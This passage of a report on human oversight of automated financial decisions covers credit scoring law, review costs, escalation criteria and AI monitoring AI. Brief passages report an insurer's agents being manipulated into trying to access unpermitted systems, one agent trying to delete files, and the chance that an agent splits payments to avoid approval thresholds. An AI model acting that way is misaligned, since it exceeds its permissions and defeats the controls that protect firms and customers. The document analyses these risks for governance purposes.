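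*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, extended the article to companies that never lend money. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a bank a poor score for an applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

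The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed and ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter, carry out or end a contract, as Michalsons explains. The Court relied on the German court's finding that the bank refused applicants with poor scores "in almost all cases", according to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*. It also said that a different ruling would have left a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could explain the calculation but would have had no duty to do so, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

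The legal test therefore depends on how the bank behaves, regardless of its written procedures. This makes the test hard to evade, but a credit bureau may not know how each bank uses its score, and so whether the score counts as a decision. Suppose two banks buy the same score. One refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score badly, and the other phones them all and lends to 40. The score is probably a decision when the first bank uses it and only information when the second does. The Court also did not say how strongly a lender must draw on a score for it to count as a decision. Presumably a 98% refusal rate is enough, but 70% might not be.

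A lender's staff may be reviewing scores properly even if they agree with nearly all of them. But the lender needs evidence of how they reach their decisions, such as the documents they opened and the reasons they recorded, because the GDPR requires firms to demonstrate that they comply.

According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. A lender must therefore qualify for one of the three exceptions before it automates a refusal. The judges sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German law on credit scoring provided such an exception.

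### Enforcement and explanation

The largest penalty for breaking these rules was for automated decisions about taxi drivers. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in 2026, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers for low ratings. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France.

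Uber has appealed. It says that people are now involved in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). The case matters to banks and payment firms because they also suspend accounts when software suspects fraud, and a frozen account can stop someone from paying their rent.

An applicant can challenge a decision only if they know what produced it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not be, since few people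 could use it.

A lender could tell the electrician, for example, that the model estimated her risk of default at 11% and would have estimated it at 6% if her income had not fallen. She would then know what evidence to send without seeing the model's weights, so the lender could keep most of its method secret.

If a firm claims that even this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

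### Attempts to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to list the cases in which a firm may automate a decision, instead of starting from the individual's right not to be subject to an automated one. The proposal would also make clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

The second change would matter most to lenders. A loan officer can decide almost any loan application, so on a strict reading of the current text, automation is hardly ever necessary. Lenders say they could not offer decisions within minutes, or make very small loans, if an officer had to read every file. The proposed wording would largely settle this in their favour, although they would still have to offer human intervention after the decision.

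The original Article 22 was still in force in mid-October 2026, when Rijo described the Commission's proposal as an attempt to change how authorities interpret the article. The EU had passed a different "digital omnibus" that summer, but it amended the AI Act and did not change Article 22.

### Consumer credit and the AI Act

A lender can avoid Article 22 by having a person make a real decision, but it can't avoid the EU's second Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) that way. The directive covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data. Member states must apply it from 20 November 2026.

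The consumer can then ask for human intervention, which has three parts under the directive. The lender must clearly explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing; hear the consumer's point of view; and, on request, review both the assessment and the decision. When it refuses an application, it must tell the consumer about the automated processing and how to contest the result.

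For most household borrowers, this makes the dispute over the word "solely" less important. But the directive covers only people who borrow for private purposes, generally up to €100,000. An electrician who wants a van for her business would have to rely on the GDPR. The directive also doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will have more information than the software used. A lender could have somebody reread the same figures and reach the same answer, so the value of the review depends largely on whether the reviewer considers what the applicant has said.

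Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by stopping them. Article 26 requires firms that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals count as high-risk, but systems that detect financial fraud or score only companies don't.

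Lenders were due to comply from August 2026, but the amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review. Until then, a lender in the EU does not breach Article 14 by using a scoring system that its staff have no practical way to override, though it may be breaching the GDPR.

### Britain's looser rule

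Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU and replaced it on 5 February 2026. Firms previously needed an exception to make significant decisions by software alone, but may now make most of them that way. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, challenge the outcome and obtain human intervention, according to Mondaq's *UK Data Protection And Privacy Reform Goes Live* (2026).

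The old restriction remains for special category data, such as information about health, religion or trade union membership. This may affect lenders who analyse bank transactions, because payments to a clinic, a church or a union can reveal such information. A model might detect a pattern of hospital payments even though nobody at the bank intended it to use health information.

Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, which leaves much to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The ICO consulted on draft guidance between March and May 2026 and planned to publish a final version that summer. It must also write a code of practice, which is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An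 AI Code*. The code will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account.

*UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), Dechert's summary of how the ICO's draft applies to recruitment, says that firms should thoroughly assess the level of human involvement and be cautious about letting a tool make the final decision rather than just analyse a candidate's data. The ICO also expects recruiters to review their tools for bias every month. Lenders should probably expect something similar, though they can test for bias more easily than most recruiters because they learn which borrowers repaid.

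British courts may consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments but don't have to follow them, because both came after Brexit took full effect. A British credit bureau therefore can't be sure whether its scores count as decisions.

The British rule reflects how lending works more accurately, because it lets a bank admit that software made the decision. Its weakness is that an applicant has to ask for help. As Green pointed out about appeals in general, many people harmed by a decision won't complain. The EU's exceptions have the same weakness once a lender qualifies for one.

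### What financial supervisors expect

Data protection law gives rights to the applicant. Financial supervisors are more concerned with whether a firm is in control of its own systems, so their expectations also cover payments, trading and work that affects no individual directly. (Trading firms have separate and much more detailed rules.)

The Financial Stability Board made the broadest statement in its June 2026 draft, which called oversight meaningful when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Most of the legal tests leave out incentive. A clerk judged only by how many files he closes has a reason not to read them, even if he has the training and authority to overrule the score. The draft suggested measuring and rewarding the quality of reviewers' decisions, and having people who did not build a system monitor it after launch.

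The Board published its final version on 15 October 2026. In it, the Board says that more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses, and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must ask for approval, as CNA reported. The intensity of oversight should also depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026).

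The manufacturer's rule that sends a changed account number or an invoice above £5,000 to a person is one such trigger. Separate software should enforce these triggers because people may be able to manipulate the agents. In one of the Board's case studies, a large life insurer found in testing that people could get its agents to try to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

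The Board also dropped its draft suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version warns that agents do not reason like humans, may interpret goals in unexpected ways, and can behave differently when they get new tools or instructions, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

A manager who has watched an employee handle 500 payments correctly can reasonably trust them with the next one, because the employee will still understand the job tomorrow. An agent with the same record may fail on payment 501 because somebody connected it to a new database overnight, so the firm should test it again after every such change. The comparison with employees was useful as a reminder to give each agent an identity, limited permissions and a responsible manager, but firms can keep those controls without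 it.

Under the draft, AI may have to do the monitoring in some cases, while people and firms remain accountable. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* presents this as an admission that human oversight has reached its limits. As a bank runs more agents, its staff can watch less of the agents' work as it happens.

The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices are not binding, but Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expects them to influence national supervisors, whose approaches vary.

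The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would have firms assess each AI system by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. A bank that follows its software in 43,950 of 44,000 cases relies on it almost completely, regardless of the clerk's job title.

American bank supervisors have long treated human involvement as a matter of checking models. In a 2011 letter on the subject, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve asked for "effective challenge" from people with the competence, incentives and influence to get a model changed. That describes a validation team far better than the clerk. A 2026 letter on model risk, SR 26-2, excludes agentic AI. Such letters are written for models like an ordinary credit score. A bank that has an agent collect documents and propose a decision gets no guidance from SR 26-2 on supervising the agent, but it still has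 a general duty to operate safely.

FINRA, which regulates American brokers, addressed AI agents directly in its 2026 oversight report. The risks it lists include agents acting without human validation and approval, and agents exceeding the authority their users meant to give them. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to have a person in the loop and how to track what agents do, but it leaves those decisions to each firm.

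The European Banking Authority, which writes common standards for EU banks, reported in November 2025 that it had found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and existing banking law. Banks can therefore base much of their AI oversight on the controls they already have for credit models. They still need to check that those controls protect the applicant as well as the bank, since banking law mainly aims to keep banks solvent.

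Britain relies heavily on personal accountability. Each senior manager at a bank is responsible for a defined area, and regulators can act against a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620 over his supervision of a supplier before a failed computer migration. The case did not involve AI, but it shows that a manager can be liable for a system without having operated it. In lending, the same rule would apply to the executive who decided that one clerk could confirm 200 scores a day, which reduces the danger that the clerk becomes a moral crumple zone.

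### Conditions for oversight that works

A review may do no good even if the reviewer has the right powers. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful if the person's active involvement improves the system's decisions, and effective if it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm.

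Those standards are harder to meet than California's. A reviewer who understands the score, reads the whole file and has full authority satisfies California's definition even if he overrules the software mostly when it is right. A lender could therefore comply and still make worse decisions than the software would alone. To meet the Supervisor's standard, it would have to measure results, for instance by planting errors and re-examining overrides.

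The paper also says that firms and lawmakers wrongly assume that a decision is not automated if a person supervises the system, that operators have the authority to decide and know what to do, and that explanations improve their oversight. The conditions it recommends include enough time for each review, fair working conditions, training, and a clear interface. It adds that organisations should not use the operator as a scapegoat when the system fails, and that the operator needs "fitting intentions", which means wanting to do the job properly rather than just clear the queue. The paper also recommends auditing decisions, re-examining samples of them and collecting feedback from the people affected.

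It does not claim to interpret the law, so a lender breaks no rule by ignoring its advice. But a court deciding whether a review was more than a formality would probably ask about the same things.

### The clerk's 200 scores

The clerk fails nearly every test, with different consequences.

| Rule | Does his confirmation count? | What follows for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not | It needs an exception and, if it relies on a contract or consent, must offer human intervention |
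| SCHUFA judgment | Probably not, if the score comes from a bureau | The bureau's score is itself a decision, so the bureau has duties too |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Makes no difference | A consumer can demand an explanation and a review either way |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Not as oversight, without training, authority and support | It must give him these or choose another overseer |
| British Act | Probably not | It may automate the decision but must offer the safeguards |
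| California, from January 2027 | No, because he lacks authority | Its duties for automated decisions apply, unless the data are exempt |

Suppose the lender lets him change results without asking permission and trains him to understand the score. He then formally has the powers that California requires, but he still has only 2 minutes and 15 seconds per applicant. If he needs ten minutes to read a file properly, he can review 45 a day and would still just be confirming the score for the other 155.

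The lender could hire more clerks. Or, if an exception or the British rule allows it, the lender could accept that the software makes the decisions and have the clerk hear challenges. If ten of the 200 applicants asked for a review, he would have 45 minutes for each, enough to read the accounts, phone the applicant and find out why her income fell.

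## What human involvement costs in time and money

To spend ten minutes on each of its 200 daily applications, the lender would need four or five clerks instead of one. If a clerk costs £30 an hour with overheads, the reviews would cost £1,000 a day, or £5 per application, compared with £225 a day for the single clerk.

Wages are the easiest cost to see because they appear in a budget. But review also makes applicants wait. If six good borrowers a day accept a rival's offer instead of waiting, and the lender would have earned £200 on each, it loses £1,200 a day, more than it spends on the clerks. It may never notice, since few applicants explain why they left. Review also limits how many applications the lender can handle. Five clerks can read 225 files a day, so it can't handle 400, however quickly its software scores them. And if people must examine each new model before launch, the lender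 adopts better software later and loses what it would have saved or earned in the meantime.

Applicants bear much of the burden of waiting, so a lender that counts only its own costs will tend to hire too few people to do the checks it requires.

### Why delay rises sharply near full capacity

How long a case waits depends heavily on how busy the reviewer is. Suppose a fraud analyst can handle *m* payments an hour, and *a* payments an hour arrive for review. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time in hours from a payment's arrival to its completion is

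*W* = 1 / (*m* − *a*)

If a review takes five minutes on average, *m* is 12. The table uses the same wage of £30 an hour.

| Payments arriving per hour | Share of time the analyst is busy | Average time to completion | Wage cost per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | £5.00 |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | £3.00 |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour | £2.73 |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | £2.61 |

The delay rises so steeply because payments arrive in bunches. An analyst who can review 12 payments an hour and receives 10 clears a backlog of six in about three hours. If 11.5 arrive each hour, the same backlog takes about 12 hours to clear, and more bunches will probably arrive before it does. Quiet spells don't make up for this, because nobody can review a payment before it arrives.

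Increasing the analyst's load from 10 payments an hour to 11.5 saves 39p per payment in wages but adds 90 minutes to the average time. A manager who looks only at wages will overlook that delay and want the analyst to be busy all the time.

A little more care can have the same effect. If 10 payments arrive per hour and the analyst spends five and a half minutes on each instead of five, the average time to a decision rises from 30 minutes to 66. The easiest way for the analyst to shorten the queue is to review each payment less thoroughly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping when volumes are high.

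The formula assumes one reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary a lot. It gives a long-run average, so an analyst who starts each morning with an empty queue won't usually reach two hours. If two analysts share a queue of 22 payments an hour, each payment takes about 31 minutes on average, compared with an hour if each analyst has a separate queue of 11. If 13 payments an hour arrive for one analyst, the backlog grows by eight in every eight-hour day, so there is no long-run average.

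### Measured and estimated costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable run costs of an AI agent that does customer service for a bank. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, make up another 20 to 25%. The estimate leaves out fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey gives no sample or method beyond "our analysis", and it sells advice on adopting agents. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an executive at MongoDB, a database company that sells to banks, repeats the figure to argue that approving too much by hand undermines the savings from automation.

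Oversight can make up a high share of the total cost without being expensive. If it accounts for 72 cents of every dollar and tokens for 23 cents, halving token prices raises oversight's share to 81%, even though the reviewers cost the same as before. McKinsey also gives an illustrative example of opening a bank account, in which two to four teams of people oversee five to seven agents and the total cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to $10–30. If those numbers are roughly right, a bank can pay for a good deal of oversight and still save most of the original cost.

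The Financial Stability Board (FSB) describes a large insurer whose sales staff send its underwriters about 4,000 enquiries a month for preliminary assessments of clients. An assessment used to take one business day in simple cases and two or three in complex ones. The insurer reports that AI now produces a draft in about 45 seconds, but underwriters still review it. If each review takes ten minutes, 4,000 of them take 667 hours a month, the work of four or five people. Drafts can queue for review as enquiries once queued for assessment, so the 45-second figure doesn't measure how long sales staff wait for an answer they can use.

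Another of the FSB's cases suggests how much staff time can limit volume. A global bank piloted a tool that gathers information and drafts proposals for the managers who look after its corporate clients. The bank reports that the managers' preparation time fell by about half, and that they had around three times as much dialogue with clients and could serve companies they had previously neglected. The FSB doesn't name the bank or the insurer, and both supplied their own figures.

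Fraud and money-laundering checks can be expensive because most alerts turn out to be innocent. The fraud analysts in the online retail experiment took between 51 and 79 seconds per order, which comes to 43p to 66p at £30 an hour. Money-laundering alerts usually take longer. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 banks in 2018. In 2017 they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one report for every 25 alerts. Reviewing the other 24 wasn't necessarily a waste, since somebody had to check them to find out that they were innocent. The banks spent about $2.4 billion on the wider compliance work, or at most $150 per alert, though they had an interest in showing that the rules were a burden. The FSB reports that language models now save significant time in these investigations but doesn't say how much.

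*The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2019), an independent study, found that American lenders with largely online, automated processes handled mortgage applications about 20% faster than other lenders, after adjusting for differences between the loans. Their borrowers did not default more often. When applications across the market doubled, processing took almost two weeks longer at traditional lenders and about one week longer at the automated ones, as one would expect if people's time was the bottleneck. The study predates AI agents, and the faster lenders still employed underwriters.

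Involving customers can also cost them money. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Controllability in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied a robo-adviser, which is software that manages people's investments. Giving customers control over the process raised their attention by about 29% and revived their deposits, which brought the platform more business. But it also cut customers' returns by 3.9 percentage points, because they adjusted their portfolios by hand too often.

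### Payments that must arrive in ten seconds

Some payments must be completed too quickly for any affordable number of reviewers to check them. The EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 requires instant transfers in euros to reach the recipient within ten seconds, at any hour of any day. Banks in the euro area have had to accept these transfers since January 2025 and offer them since October 2025.

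Banks used to check each transfer against sanctions lists. Software compared the payer's and recipient's names with the lists, and if a name looked similar, an employee checked whether it belonged to the person listed. Nobody can do that in the ten seconds allowed for an instant transfer, so banks rejected instant transfers that raised an alert, even though most alerts were false.

The regulation replaced sanctions checks during instant transfers with regular checks of each bank's customers. A bank must compare its customers with the EU's lists of people and organisations whose assets are frozen, at least once a day and immediately after new sanctions take effect. It may not check the payer and the recipient against those lists during an instant transfer. Both parties are still covered because each bank checks its own customers.

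Suppose a shopkeeper shares his name with a sanctioned arms dealer and makes 50 instant transfers a year. If the bank checks every transfer, it could stop all 50. If it instead checks him as a customer, an employee can compare his date of birth and address with the sanctions list once, without delaying any payment, and the bank can rely on the result until his details or the list change.

The ban on checking each transfer covers only the EU's own asset freezes, not American or national sanctions lists, and banks must still look for fraud and money laundering. They must also compare the recipient's name with the account number and warn the payer of a mismatch before the payer approves the transfer, which makes the customer the human reviewer. In Britain, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to hold a payment for up to four business days while it investigates since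 October 2024.

When a bank relies on checking its customers, a fault in that check affects every payment those customers make. Starling, a British online bank, discovered in 2023 that its software had for years checked customers against only a fraction of the sanctions list. The FCA fined it about £29 million in 2024. Employees could not have found the fault by reviewing alerts, however carefully, because the missing names never triggered any.

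### The case against routine review

Some regulators, as well as firms that want to save money, object that reviewing decisions individually doesn't work well enough to justify its cost. According to Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggest that checking individual outputs doesn't adequately manage the risks of generative AI, and that firms should instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process. Regulators don't profit from cheaper reviews, so their doubts deserve more weight than a software vendor's. But making someone responsible for the process doesn't settle who, if anyone, should check a particular payment.

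Agents make the objection stronger, because they take many steps quickly. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that members from banks, technology companies and universities thought agents might speed up decisions so much that existing escalation procedures and kill switches would struggle to keep up. One member expected errors to become harder to detect as AI spread, so firms might have to monitor the individual parts of a system in real time rather than its outputs. Some members also questioned the use of kill switches, because shutting down a faulty system could block payments across the financial system.

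Firms at the Bank of England's roundtables also worried that their risk departments' caution about AI might delay its introduction, but they disagreed about whether the departments were too cautious. Possible reasons for the caution included a shortage of people who understand AI and a wish to be able to prove compliance to supervisors. Several participants thought the traditional way of validating models, which emphasises understanding how inputs lead to outputs, would become unsustainable as the number of agents grew. The participants all came from regulated firms, which would save money if validation became simpler, and the Bank did not identify who said what.

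Nobody knows what such delays cost. BCG's *How Retail Banks Can Put Agentic AI to Work* forecasts that agents could reduce banks' costs by 30 to 40% by 2030, but BCG advises banks on these projects. If a new system would save a bank £20 million a year, six months of extra validation costs £10 million in lost savings. The validation is worth that if it has a one in ten chance of preventing a £200 million loss, but not if it only repeats tests the bank has already done. Delay can also make a bank less safe. According to PYMNTS, the FSB's final report lists a weaker ability to detect and manage cyber threats among the risks of not adopting AI.

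In July 2026 the Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large financial firms, asked the FSB to avoid any wording that might seem to require human oversight of every use of AI (GFMA, 2026). It argued that for low-risk uses, automatic alerts, comparisons with other models and independent testing may be effective and easier to sustain than manual steps that add no value. It also wrote that oversight should be judged by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step formally exists. Under that principle a firm could drop a useless check, but the lender could not rely on a clerk who confirms 200 scores a day unless it could show that he catches errors.

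The FSB (2026) lists more than 120 responses to its draft, mostly from the financial industry, software vendors and consultants. Only a few came from public-interest groups such as Finance Watch and Better Markets. The FSB dropped its comparison of agents with employees, as GFMA had asked. But it strengthened its advice on overseeing agents, partly because of the feedback, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

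*Illusion of Control*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, goes further than GFMA. It argues that people think too slowly to supervise AI-driven markets, so their oversight is often illusory. It proposes automatic circuit breakers that adapt to conditions, constraints on models before approval, and agents that monitor themselves and pass only ambiguous cases to a person. It draws on cognitive science and on cases such as Knight Capital and the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

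Both cases support the argument for automatic limits. In 2010, an automatic five-second pause in trading of a major stock-index future helped to stop the fall, faster than any committee could have acted. But exchanges still needed people afterwards to cancel thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and at Knight, a person with the authority to disconnect the router could have limited the losses. The paper's abstract concludes that automated safeguards can control high-speed risks better than people can, but reports no measurements to support this. High-speed trading is also an extreme case, since most loans and supplier payments can wait an hour. Agents that monitor themselves may also fail to recognise their own mistakes, in which case nobody will hear about them.

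### What too little review costs

Saving on review can lead to much larger bills later. TD, a Canadian bank, kept the budget for its American anti-money-laundering programme roughly flat while its business grew. According to the US Department of Justice, its automatic monitoring missed 92% of its American transaction volume, about $18 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. More monitoring would have produced more alerts and required more people to read them. In October 2024, TD pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. A regulator also capped the assets of its American retail banks, which limited their growth.

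A fine can be larger than the loss from the original error. Citigroup lost $48 million on the mistaken share sale in London and then paid £61.7 million in fines. When TSB's computer migration failed in 2018, many customers could not use their accounts, and about 80,000 customers switched to other banks that year. TSB put the cost of the failure at about £330 million, including compensation, fraud losses and extra staff, and regulators later fined it almost £49 million. AI played no part in these failures, but faulty automated decisions can lead to the same kinds of cost.

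A firm can't work out from these cases how much review to pay for. Regulators investigate after something has gone wrong, so there are no comparable figures for firms that review very little without consequences. More review would not have helped in every case, since reviewers can also introduce errors. But managers are likely to underestimate the cost of too little review, because wages are due every month, whereas a penalty may come years later, when someone else is in charge.

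Remediation, or finding and correcting past mistakes, is expensive partly because a firm has to do it all at once. If the lender discovers that its model misread incomes throughout last year, it may have to reopen all 44,000 files. At 20 minutes each, this would take about 14,700 hours and cost £440,000, before any compensation. Reading 100 random files a month at the same pace would have taken 400 hours over the year and cost £12,000. If the fault affected 5% of files and the reader caught 60% of the mistakes, the lender would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake in the first month. A fault in one file in 5,000 would probably not have appeared in the sample all year, but it would have affected about nine applicants instead of 2,200.

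## Choosing which decisions a person should review

If the lender read 100 random files a month, it would learn whether its model had a widespread fault, but it would leave almost every individual decision unchecked. Some of those decisions deserve their own review, and a firm can find them by comparing the loss that a review is likely to prevent with what the review costs.

### The value of one review

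Take a single output that a person could check before it takes effect. Let *e* be the chance that it is wrong and *H* the loss that catching the error would prevent. Call the catch rate *d* here, so that *c* can stand for cost. The review prevents the loss only if the output is wrong and the reviewer notices, so on average it is worth

*e* × *d* × *H*

Against this, the firm pays *c* for the review, which includes wages and the cost of delay. The reviewer may also spoil a correct output. The output is correct with probability 1 − *e*, the reviewer wrongly changes it with probability *f*, and each false override does harm *K*. A person should therefore review the case when

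*e* × *d* × *H* > *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *K*

Suppose the software gets 2% of payments wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct payments. Each review costs $20, and each wrong change does $500 of harm. The expected cost of reviewing a payment is $20 + 0.98 × 0.01 × $500, or $24.90. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.60 × *H*, or 1.2% of *H*, where *H* is the harm from an uncorrected error. Review is therefore worthwhile when *H* is above about $2,075.

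*H* is often smaller than the payment, because it covers only the loss that would remain if the error were found later. If the firm can recover 80% of a misdirected payment the following week, catching the error in advance saves only the other 20%. The payment then has to exceed $10,375 to justify a review. The table shows how this threshold changes as the software improves.

| Software's error rate | Smallest payment worth reviewing if the firm can recover nothing | If it can recover 80% |
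|---|---|---|
| 5% | $825 | $4,125 |
| 2% | $2,075 | $10,375 |
| 0.5% | $8,325 | $41,625 |
| 0.1% | about $41,700 | about $208,000 |

These figures hold only if the reviewer keeps catching the same share of errors. If the better model has eliminated the easy mistakes and the catch rate halves to 30%, the threshold at a 0.5% error rate doubles to $16,650. The firm may then gain more by delaying payments, which makes them easier to reverse, than by hiring reviewers.

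An average error rate can also hide cases worth reviewing. If one payment in ten has an 11% chance of being wrong and the others have a 1% chance, the average is still 2%. With *H* at $1,000, reviewing 10,000 such payments loses the firm $129,000, while reviewing only the risky tenth, which is difficult to identify, gains it $41,550.

### Escalation criteria

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches oversight to the risk of the whole system. It suggests that people can monitor financial fraud detection and step in when necessary, while riskier systems need a person in the loop. This helps a firm decide which systems need the most attention. But the same fraud system may handle both a $12 payment and a $120,000 one, so the firm also needs criteria for choosing which individual cases a person should review.

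The simplest criterion is the transaction's value. The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggested human approval or dual authorisation when an agent's transaction exceeds a set amount, along with restricted access to payment systems and a record of every transaction, according to The Asian Banker. A threshold like this is easy to understand and check, but it doesn't account for *e*, the chance of error. A $50,000 rent payment to a landlord the firm has paid every month for ten years might have a 0.01% chance of being wrong, which makes a review worth $3. If a $1,500 payment to a new account has a 5% chance of being wrong, reviewing it is worth $45.

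People can also split a payment to stay below the limit, as the dishonest packaging supplier did with its invoices. An agent might do the same without dishonest intent, for example if it is told to finish an order by noon and approval takes until three. Even a limit on the total paid to each recipient fails if the software can't tell that two accounts belong to the same recipient.

A random sample can turn up mistakes that nobody anticipated, because every case has some chance of selection. It prevents little loss directly. If 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong and a reviewer catches half the errors they see, reviewing a 1% sample catches about one. The main value of the sample is that it shows how often the cases that no other criterion selected are wrong. A firm can sample large payments more heavily and adjust its estimate to account for this. If it reviews one in ten large payments and one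 in 200 small ones, each error it finds in a large payment represents about ten such errors, and each error in a small payment represents about 200.

Random review also deters fraud. If the manufacturer reviews 5% of its small invoices at random, a supplier who sends six false ones has about a 26% chance of having at least one reviewed. With 50 false invoices, the chance is 92%.

Novelty is a useful criterion because software tends to be less reliable on cases unlike those it learned from. A firm might escalate a supplier's first invoice, or everything an agent does in the week after it receives a new tool. But this rule misses gradual change. If a supplier raises its prices by 2% a month, no invoice looks unusual compared with the previous one, but after two years the price has risen by 61%. The rule also selects newcomers more often, including recent immigrants with short credit histories.

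Customers can also select cases by asking for a review. Asking takes effort, so those who ask are probably more likely than average to have a good reason, and they may know facts that are missing from the model's data. But this criterion misses people who never appeal, and it misses errors in the customer's favour because hardly anyone complains about those. For example, a supplier that receives the same payment twice may not report it, and a borrower who gets a loan she can't afford because the software overstated her income may not object until she falls behind.

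### Software that monitors software

The Asian Banker reports that the Financial Stability Board's draft accepted using AI to monitor AI agents, partly because an agent can go wrong at any of hundreds of intermediate steps. In May 2026 the International Organization of Securities Commissions, a group of securities regulators, said some of its members were experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, which it calls "AI as a judge".

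A monitor is most useful for sorting cases. Suppose 200 of 10,000 payments are wrong, and a cheap monitoring program flags 90% of the wrong ones and 3% of the correct ones. It flags 474 payments, of which 180, or 38%, are wrong. With the costs used above, a person should review a flagged payment if *H* is more than about $100. Only 20 errors remain among the 9,526 payments that the monitor passes, so the threshold for reviewing those is almost $20,000.

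This calculation fails if the monitor makes the same mistakes as the software it monitors. Suppose that 40% of the errors come from a flaw that both programs share, perhaps because they use the same language model, and that the monitor still catches 90% of the rest. It then passes 92 wrong payments instead of 20, and the threshold for reviewing a passed payment drops to about $4,300. A firm that assumed the errors were unrelated would fail to review passed payments between $4,300 and $20,000 that a person should have checked.

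The Board's draft warned that dependence on a few AI providers and on shared models could push different institutions towards the same behaviour in a downturn. The same dependence could weaken a monitor within a single firm. The experiment with pairs of AI reviewers suggested that using a different model helps, but two models trained on similar text may still misread a document in the same way. A firm can estimate how often the monitor misses errors by having people review a random sample of the cases it passed. It can also test the monitor on real errors the software has made, because errors that staff invent may be easier to catch than the ones both programs share.

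### Withholding an uncertain prediction or flagging it

Many models can indicate how uncertain each prediction is. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a lender to use this information. With selective abstention, the system withholds an uncertain prediction and the loan officer decides without it. With selective friction, the officer sees every prediction, but a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. The paper uses hypothetical cases to analyse British law and doesn't test either method on real officers.

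It measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy. If the model gives a probability *p* of default, the entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is 0 when *p* is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 50%. The electrician's estimated risk was 11%, which gives a value of 0.5.

Entropy suits a lender that approves everyone with a risk below 50%, as the paper's simplified model in effect does. The bakery's bank declines anyone above 8%, and a bank like this should escalate cases near its cut-off instead. It has little doubt about refusing an applicant with a 50% risk, even though that applicant has the highest possible entropy. An applicant with a 7.9% risk has an entropy of only 0.4, but a slight increase in the estimate would change the decision.

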